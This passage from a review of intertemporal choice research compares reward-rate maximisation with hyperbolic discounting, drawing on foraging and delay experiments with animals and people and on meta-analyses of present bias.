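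The indifference line therefore has the hyperbolic slope, R_L/R_S, whereas the best line in the yen task had a slope of 1. A second is worth ρ in both cases, but here ρ depends on the two delays. If D_S gets longer, choosing the small reward earns less per second, so each second is worth less and it makes sense to wait longer for the large reward. With rewards of 5 and 20 yen, the same rate maximiser would show a slope of 4 if each pair of delays stayed the same for a whole session, and a slope of 1 if the delays changed from trial to trial. We can therefore infer little about someone's discount function from a slope until we know how the experimenter arranged the trials.

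Rate maximisers also change their choices when both delays grow by the same amount. Suppose there is no pause, and someone can have two items in two seconds or four items in eight. The first option yields one item per second and the second yields half an item per second, so the first is better. With ten seconds added to both delays, the first yields two items in 12 seconds, or 0.17 per second, and the second yields four in 18 seconds, or 0.22 per second, so the second is better. The choice switches when the added time passes four seconds, whether that time falls before or after the reward.

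This switch happens between two situations, whereas people who abandon a plan change their preference within one. Suppose the person in the slower version chooses four items, waits ten seconds, and can then switch to getting two items after two more seconds. A rate maximiser declines, because switching would still mean getting two items in 12 seconds instead of four in 18. A hyperbolic discounter with h above 0.25 per second would accept. So rate maximisation can explain why people choose differently when both rewards are further off, but not why anyone would abandon a plan.

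Pigeons seem to foresee that they will choose a smaller, immediate reward over a larger, delayed one. In *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green (1972) offered them two seconds of access to grain immediately or four seconds after a four-second delay, and they took the smaller amount. When the birds could choose far enough ahead, they tended to pick a key that led only to the larger amount. A bird maximising its rate of food intake would not have needed that key, because it would have chosen the larger amount later anyway.

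### What a delayed reward is worth to a rate maximiser

Most people and animals also earn something between one such choice and the next. Sutlief and colleagues extend the calculation to cover this. They call any activity that takes time and usually ends in a reward a pursuit. Let r be the pursuit's reward and t the time it takes. Let t_out be the average time spent on everything else each time the pursuit comes round, and ρ_out the reward rate during that time. The value V of the pursuit is the immediate reward that would leave the person's overall rate unchanged:

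(V + ρ_out·t_out)/t_out = (r + ρ_out·t_out)/(t + t_out)

Solving for V gives

V = (r − ρ_out·t)/(1 + t/t_out)

In one of the paper's examples, the pursuit yields 4 units in 4 seconds, and the person earns 0.7 units in the 3 seconds outside it. The outside rate is 0.233 units per second, so the pursuit means forgoing 0.93 units, which leaves 3.07. Dividing this by 1 + 4/3 gives a value of 1.31. As a check, pursuing the reward brings in 4.7 units every 7 seconds and taking 1.31 immediately brings in 2.01 units every 3 seconds, which are both 0.67 units per second.

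This matches the rule that a delayed reward is worth R − ρD, because 4 minus four seconds at 0.67 per second is also 1.31. The longer formula separates two costs that ρ combines. Sutlief and colleagues use "opportunity cost" only for the 0.93 units that the person would have earned outside, and call the other 1.75 units the "apportionment cost". This second cost arises because a long pursuit takes up a large share of each cycle, so its reward comes less often. It remains even if the person earns nothing outside, in which case the formula reduces to r/(1 + t/t_out), a pure hyperbola.

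The derivation also gives a meaning to the 1 in Mazur's hyperbola. Sutlief and colleagues quote an interview in which Ainslie recalled that "it never became fully clear how to interpret this 1". For a rate maximiser, the 1 is the time spent outside the pursuit, divided by itself.

Researchers have usually regarded three patterns as signs that people value delayed rewards irrationally. In the delay effect, people switch to the larger reward when both delays grow, as in the example with two and four items. In the magnitude effect, they discount large rewards less steeply than small ones, and in the sign effect they discount losses less steeply than gains. The formula produces all three. Here are the last two, with the same outside earnings as before and a delay of four seconds:

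| Outcome after 4 seconds | Value now | Share of its size that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 2 | 0.46 | 23% |
| Gain of 4 | 1.31 | 33% |
| Gain of 8 | 3.03 | 38% |
| Loss of 4 | −2.11 | 53% |

Waiting the four seconds means missing 0.93 units of earnings, whatever the outcome. That is nearly half of a gain of 2 but only about an eighth of a gain of 8. When the outcome is a loss, the missed earnings add to it, so the delay shrinks a loss less than it shrinks a gain of the same size.

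Both effects should shrink as outside earnings fall, and disappear when there are none. If life outside the pursuit brings more losses than gains, the sign effect should reverse. The formula also implies that people should refuse some rewards. In the example, a gain of 4 is worth nothing at a delay of about 17 seconds, and the person should turn it down at longer delays. The ordinary hyperbola never falls below zero, so it can't predict that anyone will refuse a reward.

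### A short-sighted rule that works in a patch

Biologists who study foraging had noticed the link to hyperbolas much earlier. In *Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, Alex Kacelnik (1997) pointed out that when animals make the same choice repeatedly, hyperbolic discounting coincides with maximising the rate of gain. But this doesn't fully explain how impatient animals are. In laboratory tasks they often behave as though a reward loses half its value in a few seconds. Under hyperbolic discounting, value halves at a delay of 1/h, which equals T for a rate maximiser, so T would also have to be a few seconds. If animals were maximising their rate of gain, lengthening the pause should make them much more patient, but *Rationalizing Decision-Making* cites a series of experiments in which the effect didn't match that prediction.

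In *The Adaptive Value of Preference for Immediacy*, David Stephens and Dack Anderson (2001) suggested that animals follow a rule that works well in the wild but badly in the laboratory. A wild animal is often already feeding in a patch, such as a clump of flowers, and must decide whether to stay for more or move on. It seldom chooses between two rewards that appear side by side. Stephens and Anderson gave blue jays both kinds of problem, with matching amounts and times.

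Suppose a bird faces an either-or choice between the earlier two-item and four-item options, each followed by a ten-second pause. If it compares only the rates up to the next meal, it chooses two items, because that option gives one item per second and the four-item option gives half an item per second. This is a mistake, because with the pause included, the four-item option gives 0.22 items per second and the two-item option gives 0.17.

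In the patch version, the bird gets two items after two seconds and can then stay six more seconds for another two, or leave and start again. Staying pays two items in six seconds, or 0.33 per second. Leaving means ten seconds of travel and two of feeding for two items, or 0.17 per second. The same short-sighted comparison now gives the right answer, because the travel time comes before the next meal and so the bird counts it. This works for any amounts and delays, since staying is better in the short run exactly when

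(R_L − R_S)/(D_L − D_S) > R_S/(T + D_S)

and this inequality holds exactly when R_L/(T + D_L) is greater than R_S/(T + D_S).

The argument is elegant, but the evidence that animals use one rule for both problems is poor. *Choice and context*, a follow-up study with captive blue jays, tested that claim specifically, and the results did not support it.

There is better evidence that impatience in an either-or task doesn't carry over to a patch. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, gave four rhesus monkeys a mix of both tasks in the same sessions. The monkeys were much more patient in the patch. Foraging equations with no adjustable parameters described when they left the patch, while the h fitted to their either-or choices described their leaving times badly. A monkey that was unusually impatient in one task on a given day was no more likely to be impatient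 in the other. If h measured a lasting trait, it should have predicted behaviour in the patch better.

The contrast between impatient laboratory choices and near-perfect foraging doesn't hold for every species and task. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* reports much the same preferences in both settings, and one discounting model could account for both. In *Subjective costs drive overly patient foraging strategies in rats* (2013), rats could wait for an item of food or go on to the next. They waited so long for slow items that they ate less than they would have by skipping them.

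### The pause that animals overlook

An animal can be bad at maximising its reward rate simply because it loses track of part of the time. It is most likely to lose track of the pause between getting one reward and making the next choice.

Tommy Blanchard and colleagues (2013) tested this with monkeys in *Postreward Delays and Systematic Biases in Measures of Animal Temporal Discounting*. In their standard task, the delay before the reward and the pause after it always added up to six seconds, so both options took equally long. An animal that counted both the delay and the pause would always have taken the larger reward. In another version, the pause was the same after either option, and the experimenters varied it from zero to ten seconds.

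They then fitted a model in which the monkeys maximised their reward rate but could be wrong about the length of the pause. According to *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine*, the fitted pause was shorter than the real one in both versions. A rate maximiser who believes the pause lasts w seconds ranks options by R/(w + D), a hyperbola with h = 1/w, so believing the pause is shorter makes the discounting look steeper.

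An invented example shows how this could reverse a choice in the standard task. Suppose the larger reward is 3 units after five seconds, with a one-second pause, and the smaller is 2 units after two seconds, with a four-second pause. The true rates are 0.5 units per second for the larger reward and 0.33 for the smaller. An animal that counts only a quarter of each pause treats the larger reward as 3 units in 5.25 seconds and the smaller as 2 units in 3 seconds, so the smaller one looks better, at 0.67 units per second against 0.57.

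If animals miss the pause, pointing it out should make them more patient, and it does. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* cites experiments in which either a signal showing the length of the pause or a small extra reward at the end of it reduced discounting. A fixed dislike of waiting wouldn't predict this, because neither change affects the delay before the main reward. (The extra reward also adds a little to what each trial pays, so the signal is the cleaner test.)

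It is less clear why animals overlook the pause. They may find it hard to learn about an interval that begins after the reward. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* proposes that animals time events more precisely when they can influence the outcome, which they can do before a reward but not after it.

### Too little weight on the rest of the time

Sutlief and colleagues argue that the error extends beyond the pause to all the time spent outside the current pursuit. They start from two findings that seem to conflict. In either-or tasks, animals take the smaller-sooner reward when the larger one would earn more. But several studies have found that animals are close to optimal when they can take or leave a single reward.

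They calculated how an agent would decide if it misjudged the time, the reward, or both in proportion, either outside the pursuit or inside it. Most of these errors lead to mistakes in both kinds of decision. For example, an agent that underestimates only the outside time will think it earns faster there than it does, and will turn down rewards it should accept. An agent would produce both findings only if it got both reward rates right but gave too little weight to the time outside, compared with the time inside. They call this explanation the Malapportionment Hypothesis.

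One of their pairs of rewards is 2.5 units in 2.5 seconds and 5 units in 8.5 seconds. Suppose the agent also spends six seconds outside, earning nothing. It then earns 0.34 units per second if it chooses the larger reward and 0.29 if it chooses the smaller one. An agent that counts only 30% of the outside time, or 1.8 seconds, calculates these rates as 0.49 for the larger reward and 0.58 for the smaller, so it chooses the smaller reward and earns about 15% less than it could. Any agent that counts fewer than 3.5 of the six seconds makes the same mistake.

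In a take-or-leave decision, the agent should accept a reward whenever r/t is higher than ρ_out. The error does not affect these decisions because the comparison does not include t_out.

The hypothesis can also explain why an animal might abandon a plan, which correct rate maximisation can't. When ten seconds are added to both delays in the earlier choice between two items and four, those seconds are at first part of both pursuits, so even an agent with this bias counts them and chooses four. Once they have passed, they are time outside the pursuit. If the agent can then choose again and counts only three of the ten seconds, it compares two items in five seconds (0.4 per second) with four in eleven (0.36) and switches to two. Sutlief and colleagues do not work through this case, but it follows from their account and resembles what the pigeons did.

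Their paper is theoretical and has no new data, so the hypothesis depends on how reliable the two findings are. The rats that waited too long are hard for the hypothesis to explain, because they made poor take-or-leave decisions by being too patient. *Rats Value Time Differently on Equivalent Foraging and Delay-Discounting Tasks* (Evan Carter and David Redish, 2016) offers some support, because the rats chose differently in two tasks with the same economics. Carter and Redish's model shrinks all the time in which the animal is not pursuing a reward, but lets the animal compare each reward with the true rate of the environment. Malapportionment also shrinks the time spent on other rewards.

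### A limited memory

Another possibility is that animals judge time correctly but look at only a short stretch of it. Namboodiri, Mihalas and colleagues (2014), in *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time*, proposed that an animal maximises its reward rate over a window made up of its recent past and the delay to the next reward. If a is the reward rate it remembers and T_ime is the length of past it draws on, a delayed reward is worth

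V = (r − a·t)/(1 + t/T_ime)

This has the same form as the formula from Sutlief and colleagues, but it depends on a property of the animal, T_ime, instead of a property of the environment, t_out. An animal that draws on more of its past will be more patient, even if its environment stays the same.

Namboodiri and colleagues give several reasons for a limited window. Foraging models usually assume that the current trial repeats forever, which no wild animal can count on. Planning for every possible sequence of choices isn't feasible either, since a hundred either-or choices can unfold in 2^100 ways. An animal might also starve while waiting for a large reward, even one that gives it food at a slightly better rate. For example, 11,000 units of food after 100 days works out to 110 units a day, while 10 units after a tenth of a day works out to 100.

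Remembering past rewards also helps an agent make choices that ordinary discounting gets wrong. In one simulation, the agent must sometimes choose between losing one cent after a second and gaining ten cents after 100 seconds. Because other trials often offer a five-dollar reward, the agent does better to lose the cent and move on to the next trial. Discount functions that only shrink a reward towards zero will always favour the ten cents.

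The theory ties impatience to memory. Namboodiri and colleagues cite a study in which working-memory training made people addicted to stimulants discount less steeply. This result fits the theory, though such training could reduce impatience for other reasons, and the researchers did not measure T_ime directly. Sutlief and colleagues object that the remembered period can include earlier rewards from the very pursuit the animal is considering. The animal would then overestimate what it could earn elsewhere, so it should be too impatient in take-or-leave decisions as well. The monkeys' good timing in the patch counts against that prediction.

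### A single choice about money

In all these accounts, waiting keeps the agent from doing something else. In *The Costs of Delay*, Paglieri (2013) distinguishes waiting from postponing. A monkey is waiting when it sits through a delay before getting juice. Someone who chooses 110 dollars tomorrow over 100 today is postponing, and can go to work in the meantime.

Sutlief and colleagues consider the case in which outside earnings continue during the delay. The missed earnings then drop out of the formula, leaving V = r/(1 + t/t_out). They suggest that this is why people's discount curves are often shallower than animals'. The change does make the curve shallower, but by far too little to explain the difference. In the example with 4 units in 4 seconds, it raises the value from 33% of the reward to 43%. Animals' rewards can lose half their value in seconds, while people's answers about money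 often imply that this takes months. Most of that gap would have to come from a much longer t_out.

The formula also assumes that the choice recurs and that choosing the delayed reward postpones the next round. Thaler's median respondent, who wanted 20 dollars in a month in place of 15 now, had an h of about 0.011 per day, which for a rate maximiser means a t_out of 90 days. The same offer would have to return about 90 days after each payment, and accepting the delayed 20 dollars would have to push the next offer back by a month. Nothing in the question suggests either condition. If the offer comes only once and delays nothing else, the person ends the year five dollars richer by waiting, so a rate maximiser would not discount the money at all.

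In the formula, the magnitude and sign effects come entirely from missed earnings, so they should vanish when outside earnings continue during the delay. But the review by Frederick and colleagues describes both effects in hypothetical choices about money, where people give up no earnings by waiting. The rate-maximising explanation may be correct for animals that earn nothing else while they wait, but it can't explain the same effects in questionnaires.

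Kacelnik suggested that people may treat a one-off choice as one of a series because they apply a rule that suits repeated choices. Fawcett and colleagues (2012) recommend studying animals in a similar way, by finding the rules that work in a realistic environment and then seeing what choices those rules produce in the laboratory. Kacelnik's explanation could be right, but it needs a way to predict which T a person brings to a question about money. Without that, any h a researcher measures will fit some T, and the resemblance between the two curves is weak evidence of a common cause. *Time discounting and time preference in animals* (2016) warns that the likeness behind comparisons across species "may be coincidental". Explanations based on risk, or on how hard the question is, do not require the choice to repeat.

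## Have later experiments found the same thing?

Later experiments support part of the 2006 result. When researchers change the rewards or pauses in a fixed-time task, people usually change their choices in the direction that earns more, and in several studies they came close to earning the maximum. But they seldom follow the rule that would earn the most. Someone may wait longer whenever waiting becomes more worthwhile but still wait too little every time, and following the wrong rule may reduce earnings by only a few per cent.

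### The 2006 task with other rewards and pauses

Bixter and Luhmann varied the pause in their second experiment. In their first, 47 students each did five blocks of 210 seconds. The smaller reward was always 5 points, and the larger was 12 points for one group and 24 for the other. The smaller reward took 1 to 6 seconds and the larger took 5 to 13.

Two numbers summarise each student's choices. The student takes the larger reward when

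γ + (1 − ω)D_S − ωD_L

is above zero. Here ω is the weight on the larger reward's delay, and a higher γ means more willingness to wait. The indifference line has a slope of (1 − ω)/ω, so equal weights (ω = 0.5) give a slope of 1. That is the best slope in every condition, and the best rule is then to wait up to 2γ extra seconds. The fitted values below are medians.

| Rewards and pause | Best γ | Fitted γ | Best ω | Fitted ω | Slope implied by fitted ω |
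|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 12 points, 1.5 s | 2.98 | 4.81 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 or 24 points, 1.5 s | 4.10 | 5.08 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 5 or 20 points, 1 s | 3.92 | 4.60 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 5 or 20 points, 6 s | 7.00 | 6.45 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

The fitted γ is mostly above the best one, but this doesn't mean the students were too patient, because the extra weight on D_L has the opposite effect. The share of possible delay pairs for which they preferred the larger reward is easier to compare. This was 40% when the larger reward was 12 points and 53% when it was 24, while the best thresholds correspond to about 56% and 82%. In the pause experiment, the students' shares were 46% and 67%, and the best were about 78% and nearly 100%. Both changes moved people in the right direction, but in all four conditions they chose the larger reward too rarely. The volunteers in 2006 were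 also somewhat too impatient.

The shift in the first experiment is weak evidence that people adapt to a time limit, because anyone who wants points will wait longer for 24 than for 12, even with a fixed discount function of any shape. The experiment with the pause is a better test, although it was small.

Surprisingly, the students' slopes were about one half, which is below the best slope. A hyperbolic discounter's slope would have been above it, at 2.4, 4.8 or 4 depending on the condition. The students seem to have looked mainly at how long the larger reward would take. Bixter and Luhmann suggest that this delay drew more attention because it varied more, or because the larger reward was more attractive. Versions of this task have given typical slopes of 1.1 for yen, 2.7 for juice and about 0.5 for points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fixed time limit makes people discount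 exponentially.

The students had to choose again at every step, and on fewer than 4% of trials they ended up with a different reward from the one they first chose. We can learn little from this about preference reversals, because each step shortened only the delay of the reward they had just chosen. Someone who began with the larger reward therefore had less and less reason to switch.

### Why a poor rule can still earn well

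Bixter and Luhmann simulated what each student's fitted rule would earn if the student followed it without error. The averages ranged from 92% to 96% of the maximum. (The students' actual choices included errors, so they probably earned less.)

Players can earn a high percentage of the maximum in this task without choosing optimally, because small departures from the best strategy barely reduce earnings. With the one-second pause, the best player earns about 1.9 points per second and waits up to 7.84 extra seconds for the larger reward. A player who waits only up to 6.84 extra seconds chooses differently only when the gap between the delays is between 6.84 and 7.84 seconds, which happens on roughly one trial in nine. On those trials the two options are almost equally good, and choosing the wrong one loses about one point on average. The loss is therefore about 0.1 points per trial, compared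 with average earnings of 17 points per trial.

Near the best rule, the loss grows with the square of the error, so people can be noticeably wrong and still lose little. A player who is three seconds too impatient makes three times as many mistakes as one who is one second too impatient, and loses three times as much on each, on average. The total loss is about nine times as large, but still only 6% of earnings.

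Earning 92% to 96% is impressive only if cruder strategies would have earned much less. The last two columns are rough calculations that assume evenly spread delays, rounded up to whole steps.

| Rewards and pause | Students' fitted rules | Larger reward every time | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 12 points, 1.5 s | 96% | 92% | 86% |
| 5 or 24 points, 1.5 s | 93% | 99% | 79% |
| 5 or 20 points, 1 s | 95% | 97% | 82% |
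| 5 or 20 points, 6 s | 92% | 100% | 76% |

In three of the four conditions, students would have done better by always taking the larger reward, whatever the delay, than by following their own rules. Taking the delays into account helped only when the larger reward was 12 points. So near-maximum earnings are poor evidence that people understood what they gave up by waiting.

People do find the better option when the wrong one earns them much less money. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* (Carter, Pedersen and McCullough, 2015) describes an earlier experiment that repeatedly offered people 4 cents immediately or 10 cents after 15 seconds. Taking the 4 cents each time earned far more, and only one person ever chose the 10 cents, doing so on a third of trials. For another group, a 15-second pause followed the 4 cents, so both options took equally long. Everyone in that group chose the 10 cents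 on the vast majority of trials.

### When the same choice keeps coming back

Of the tasks so far in this section, only the last repeated a single pair of options. Seinstra, Sellitto and Kalenscher (2017), in *Rate maximization and hyperbolic discounting in human experiential intertemporal decision making*, also repeated one pair at a time, with 81 people and six pairs of delays, each in its own block. The smaller reward was 5 cents and the larger was 10, with a five-second pause between trials. Nobody told the participants the amounts or delays, so they had to learn what each coloured circle led to by choosing it.

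Everyone did the six blocks in two versions. In the either-or version, they chose between the two rewards at the start. In the patch version, they first waited for 5 cents and then decided whether to stay for another 5 cents or start a new trial.

| Block | D_S | D_L | Smaller reward, cents per second | Larger reward, cents per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 s | 5 s | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 s | 10 s | 0.63 | 0.67 |
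| 3 | 3 s | 15 s | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 9 s | 11 s | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 9 s | 21 s | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 9 s | 31 s | 0.36 | 0.28 |

People generally took the larger reward less often as its delay grew, which is the right direction. But over the first seven choices in each block, the median person took the better-paying option only 64% of the time in the either-or version and 60% in the patch version. Early confusion doesn't fully explain this, because the median over the last five choices was still only 67% in both versions. Someone who took the larger reward every time would also have scored 67%, since it paid better in four of the six blocks.

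Seinstra and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people maximise their reward rate, mainly because a rate-maximising model fitted the choices better than a hyperbolic one. They compared the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly a model fits and adds two points for each parameter the researcher can adjust, so a lower score is better. The median AIC was 26.00 for the rate-maximising model and 27.37 for the hyperbolic one.

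The rate model has one adjustable parameter, for randomness. The hyperbola also has h, which adds a two-point penalty to its score, yet it scored only 1.37 points worse. The worst scores for any participant were 26.54 for the rate model and 28.54 for the hyperbola, exactly two points apart, as they would be if neither model predicted choices better than chance. The difference between the models was highly significant across participants (p < 0.001), but a fixed two-point penalty could produce that result even if the models fitted everyone equally well.

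A more basic problem is that, with a five-second pause, a rate maximiser in the either-or version ranks the rewards exactly as a hyperbolic discounter with an h of 0.2 per second would. The comparison is therefore between a hyperbola with h fixed by the task and one with h fitted to each person. Before the two-point penalty for its extra parameter, the fitted hyperbola can never do worse, so the rate model could have come out ahead by at most two points. The medians in that version differed by 0.84. Fitting h separately for each person therefore did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameter, but we can't tell from this whether people were tracking their reward rate or just had a suitable degree of impatience.

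### Why steeper discounters scored higher

People who discounted more steeply took the better-paying option more often, but the correlations were modest, at 0.25 in the either-or version and 0.30 in the patch version.

In the either-or version, a hyperbolic discounter prefers the better-paying option in all six blocks if h is between about 0.11 and 0.25 per second. The median fitted h was 0.10, so the typical person was slightly too patient. Raising h from 0.05 to 0.15 corrects the choices in blocks 3 and 6, but raising it to 0.30 makes the choice in block 2 wrong. This range of h suits these particular delays, so the result is not evidence that impatience is useful in general.

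This can't explain the correlation in the patch version, where the model favours the same options whatever h is. Both measures came from the same choices, so the fitting itself could have produced part of that correlation.

According to the paper's discussion, steeper discounters also earned more, but its table of correlations shows no such link. The correlation between h and earnings was −0.08 in the either-or version and −0.17 in the patch version, neither significant. A likely reason is that the score weights every block equally, although the money at stake differed between blocks. At the published rates, taking the better option throughout was worth about 45 cents in block 1, 24 in block 3 and 6 in block 2. Someone who often took the smaller reward by mistake in blocks 1 and 4 would look like a steep discounter and lose the most money. These losses could cancel out the gains that others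 made in blocks 3 and 6.

The earnings also can't show how close people came to the maximum. Median earnings in the either-or version were 6.70 euros, about the most anyone could have earned under the published delays, pauses and block lengths. But people chose the worse-paying option on about a third of the trials the researchers scored, so some of the actual timings must have differed from the published ones.

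### Leaning towards the larger reward

Carter and colleagues ran two experiments, with 216 and 163 students, offering rewards of 25 and 50 cents. Delays ranged from 5 to 90 seconds, and the pause was 30 or 90 seconds. Each student was given one combination of delays and pause, and made ten either-or choices and ten patch choices.

The students responded to the reward rates. In the either-or version, each extra cent per minute for the larger reward raised the odds of choosing it by about 6%, and in the patch version by four or five percentage points more. But when both options paid the same rate, students in the either-or version took the larger reward about twice as often as the smaller. They chose the two about equally often when the smaller reward paid 43 cents a minute and the larger only 25. The payoff curve is not flat there, so this error would be expensive if time were really limited.

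The researchers told the students that the session would last 90 minutes, but it ended after a set number of trials. A student who worked this out could get the most money by taking 50 cents every time. Carter and colleagues raise this possibility, which makes the lean towards the larger reward hard to interpret. It casts less doubt on the finding that students responded to the rates, because a student who was counting trials would have ignored the rates.

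The experiments also disagree about whether people decide better in the patch version than in the either-or version, so that advantage is not well established for people. Carter and colleagues found that choices followed the rates more closely in the patch version, as Stephens and Anderson had found with blue jays. Seinstra and colleagues found slightly better choices in the either-or version. The studies differed in the length of the delays and in how much they told participants, and Carter's first experiment had a programming error that gave everyone the 30-second pause in the either-or version.

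Seinstra and colleagues cite Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), *Discounting of reward sequences*, among the studies that found such an advantage, but the 25 people in that experiment only chose between a hypothetical sum now and later payments, some of them in three instalments of 1,000 dollars spread over years. It tested whether one instalment affects the value of the next. The model with the best average score discounted each instalment separately, along a version of the hyperbola, and added up the results. An exponential was the best model for seven people, more than any other single model, although some form of hyperbolic discounting better described the other 18. The study is useful on how people value a series of payments, but it had no patches, lived-through delays or time limit, so it can't show whether they maximise their earnings per second.

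### Deciding when to leave

In most recent studies of people with limited time, a person collects rewards from a patch at a falling rate and must decide when to travel to a fresh one, earning nothing on the way. The best rule, known as the marginal value theorem, is to leave when the current rate falls to ρ, the same value of time as in the yen task.

*Dopamine Modulates Dynamic Decision-Making during Foraging* (2020) reports a version in which people collected milk from fields for ten minutes in each of two environments. They stayed longer in fields that started with more milk, and longer when other fields were poor, as they should according to the theorem. But all 39 healthy participants stayed too long, by 8.0 seconds on average. In *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* (2026), Scholey, Apps and Humphries reanalysed these choices alongside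 those of 29 people who picked berries, and found the same pattern in both groups.

In this task too, large errors in timing reduce the payoff only slightly. From the task's published settings, the best average stay works out at about ten seconds, so leaving eight seconds late means staying roughly 80% too long. Doing that in every field would reduce the amount of milk collected by only about 8%.

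The curve is also lopsided. Leaving five seconds late loses about 4%, while leaving five seconds early loses about 9%. People who can't time their exit precisely therefore have some reason to aim late. *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints* (Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of several explanations for over-staying. Scholey and colleagues found that people's timing is indeed imprecise. The standard deviation of a person's leaving times, for the same kind of patch in the same environment, was typically one to five seconds and didn't shrink with practice. But even a standard deviation of five seconds would justify staying less than two seconds longer in the milk task, so most of the eight seconds of over-staying needs another explanation.

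Impatience is one possible explanation. In the milk task, leaving means going six seconds without milk before getting a faster flow, so someone who undervalues delayed rewards will stay too long. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* found that a quasi-hyperbolic discounting model best explained both over-staying and impatient either-or choices. Impatience could also explain why Bixter and Luhmann's students took the larger reward too rarely. It doesn't explain the lean towards the larger reward in Carter's patches. In one condition, staying meant waiting 85 seconds for the next 25 cents, while leaving would have brought 25 cents after 35 seconds.

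The size of the bias varies between tasks. In *Research on re-searching* (2024), people left berry patches close to the best moment, with some over-staying. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* (2024) found that gerbils did not over-stay but people did, even though the researchers had warned them that trying to find every reward would hurt their results.

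Simonelli and colleagues set the tightest time limit. Their 34 participants had either 25 or 50 seconds per trial to steer an astronaut between four areas and open boxes of coins. Rich areas held boxes with 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 coins, and poor ones held boxes with 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Opening another box in the same area took about 3.4 seconds, and reaching one in a new area took about 6.1. The marginal value theorem assumes that foraging goes on indefinitely, so the researchers did not use it and instead computed the best plan for each trial length, using each person's own speed.

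In the 25-second trials, people's earnings did not differ significantly from what the best plan would have earned, although the researchers note that the totals were small enough for a real difference to go undetected. In the 50-second trials, people earned significantly less than the best plan. They improved over the 40 trials, partly by moving faster and partly by leaving the first area sooner, but they still earned less than the maximum in the last ten trials.

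People's rule for when to leave an area was wrong even in the short trials where earnings looked best. When some areas were rich and others poor, people opened too few boxes if they started in a rich area and too many if they started in a poor one. Neither impatience nor a general reluctance to leave predicts both errors. Simonelli and colleagues suggest that people avoid extreme choices when they are unsure what they will find elsewhere. The best plan in this game was often extreme, such as emptying a rich area or leaving a poor one after a single box.

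## Are choices about days and years hyperbolic?

Researchers repeatedly find the hyperbolic pattern when they ask people about money that is weeks or years away. But only a small part of it seems to come from a preference that changes as a reward gets closer. Much of the rest appears to come from the difficulty of working out what a delayed payment is worth.

### How well the curve fits

Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal discounting when outcomes are experienced in the moment*, asked 44 students to choose between 100 hypothetical dollars, at delays from one day to ten years, and smaller amounts now. For the median student, a hyperbola explained 81% of the variation in what the delayed 100 dollars was worth. A more flexible curve did better. The researchers in effect raised the delay term to a power,

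V = R/(1 + (hD)^a)

and the average a came out at 1.8, whereas a hyperbola has an a of 1.

They did not fit an exponential. On a logarithmic time scale, an exponential is about as steep at its halfway point as this curve is when a is 1.4, so the students' average of 1.8 was further from the hyperbola than an exponential would be. That average is fragile, because the method gives great weight to answers in which the delayed money kept nearly all or nearly none of its value. Still, we can learn little about the shape of discounting from a hyperbola's good fit until someone fits an exponential to the same answers.

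When researchers do compare hyperbolic and exponential discounting, the hyperbola usually fits people's choices better. Story and colleagues describe this for money and for health, where people chose between hypothetical illnesses that a treatment could postpone. They also found that people who are more impatient about money tend to behave less healthily. Smokers discount more steeply than non-smokers, by a little over half a standard deviation. In one study, 45% of people who didn't discount a future parking fine accepted a free flu vaccination, compared with 29% of those who did. The smoking and vaccination results are about how steeply people discount, though, and an exponential's k might predict smoking as well as a hyperbola's h does.

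Losses can also produce a misleading curve. People often want to get something unpleasant over with, and *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) models how this dread affects an exponential discounter. Suppose a person discounts a future loss by 5% for each day of delay, but each day of waiting adds dread worth 2.5% of the loss, discounted at the same rate. As the delay grows, the total burden falls towards half the size of the loss. An experimenter who ignored the dread would see value falling quickly at first and slowly later.

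### Choosing in advance and choosing on the day

Asking people about near and distant pairs of dates on the same day can't show that anyone changes their mind. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, therefore followed 697 low-income high-school students in China over time. The students chose how much money or food to receive on a sooner date and how much on a later one, first in advance and again on the sooner date. Cheung and colleagues report that students took 7% more money and 4.2% more food on the sooner date when they decided that day than when they decided in advance.

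An ordinary surprise, such as an unexpected expense, might lead a single student to change plans, but across many students surprises should push some towards the sooner date and others towards the later one. The average moved towards the sooner date for both rewards, which is hard to explain without present bias, unless something happened to all the students at once. The shift was modest, with typical students moving only a small part of the reward forward.

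### Money, work and food

Most studies summarise present bias with β, a parameter of the quasi-hyperbolic model that equals 1 for someone without this bias. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles that used convex time budgets, in which people divide a sum between two dates and earn interest on whatever they leave for the later one. Some studies replaced the money with tedious work, which people could do now or put off. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies.

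The last column shows, for each β, the amount tomorrow that is worth the same as 100 now, ignoring the tiny effect of one day's ordinary discounting.

| Meta-analysis | Reward | β | Amount tomorrow equal to 100 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | Money | 0.98 | 102 |
| Imai and colleagues | Effort | 0.88 | 114 |
| Cheung and colleagues | Money | 0.94 | 107 |
| Cheung and colleagues | Anything but money | 0.75 | 133 |

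With either β for money, the average person would wait a day for 110 dollars rather than take 100 now, so they would not show the reversal that usually illustrates hyperbolic discounting. With a β of 0.75, they would take the 100. Cheung and colleagues place β for effort between β for money and β for other rewards, such as things people consume.

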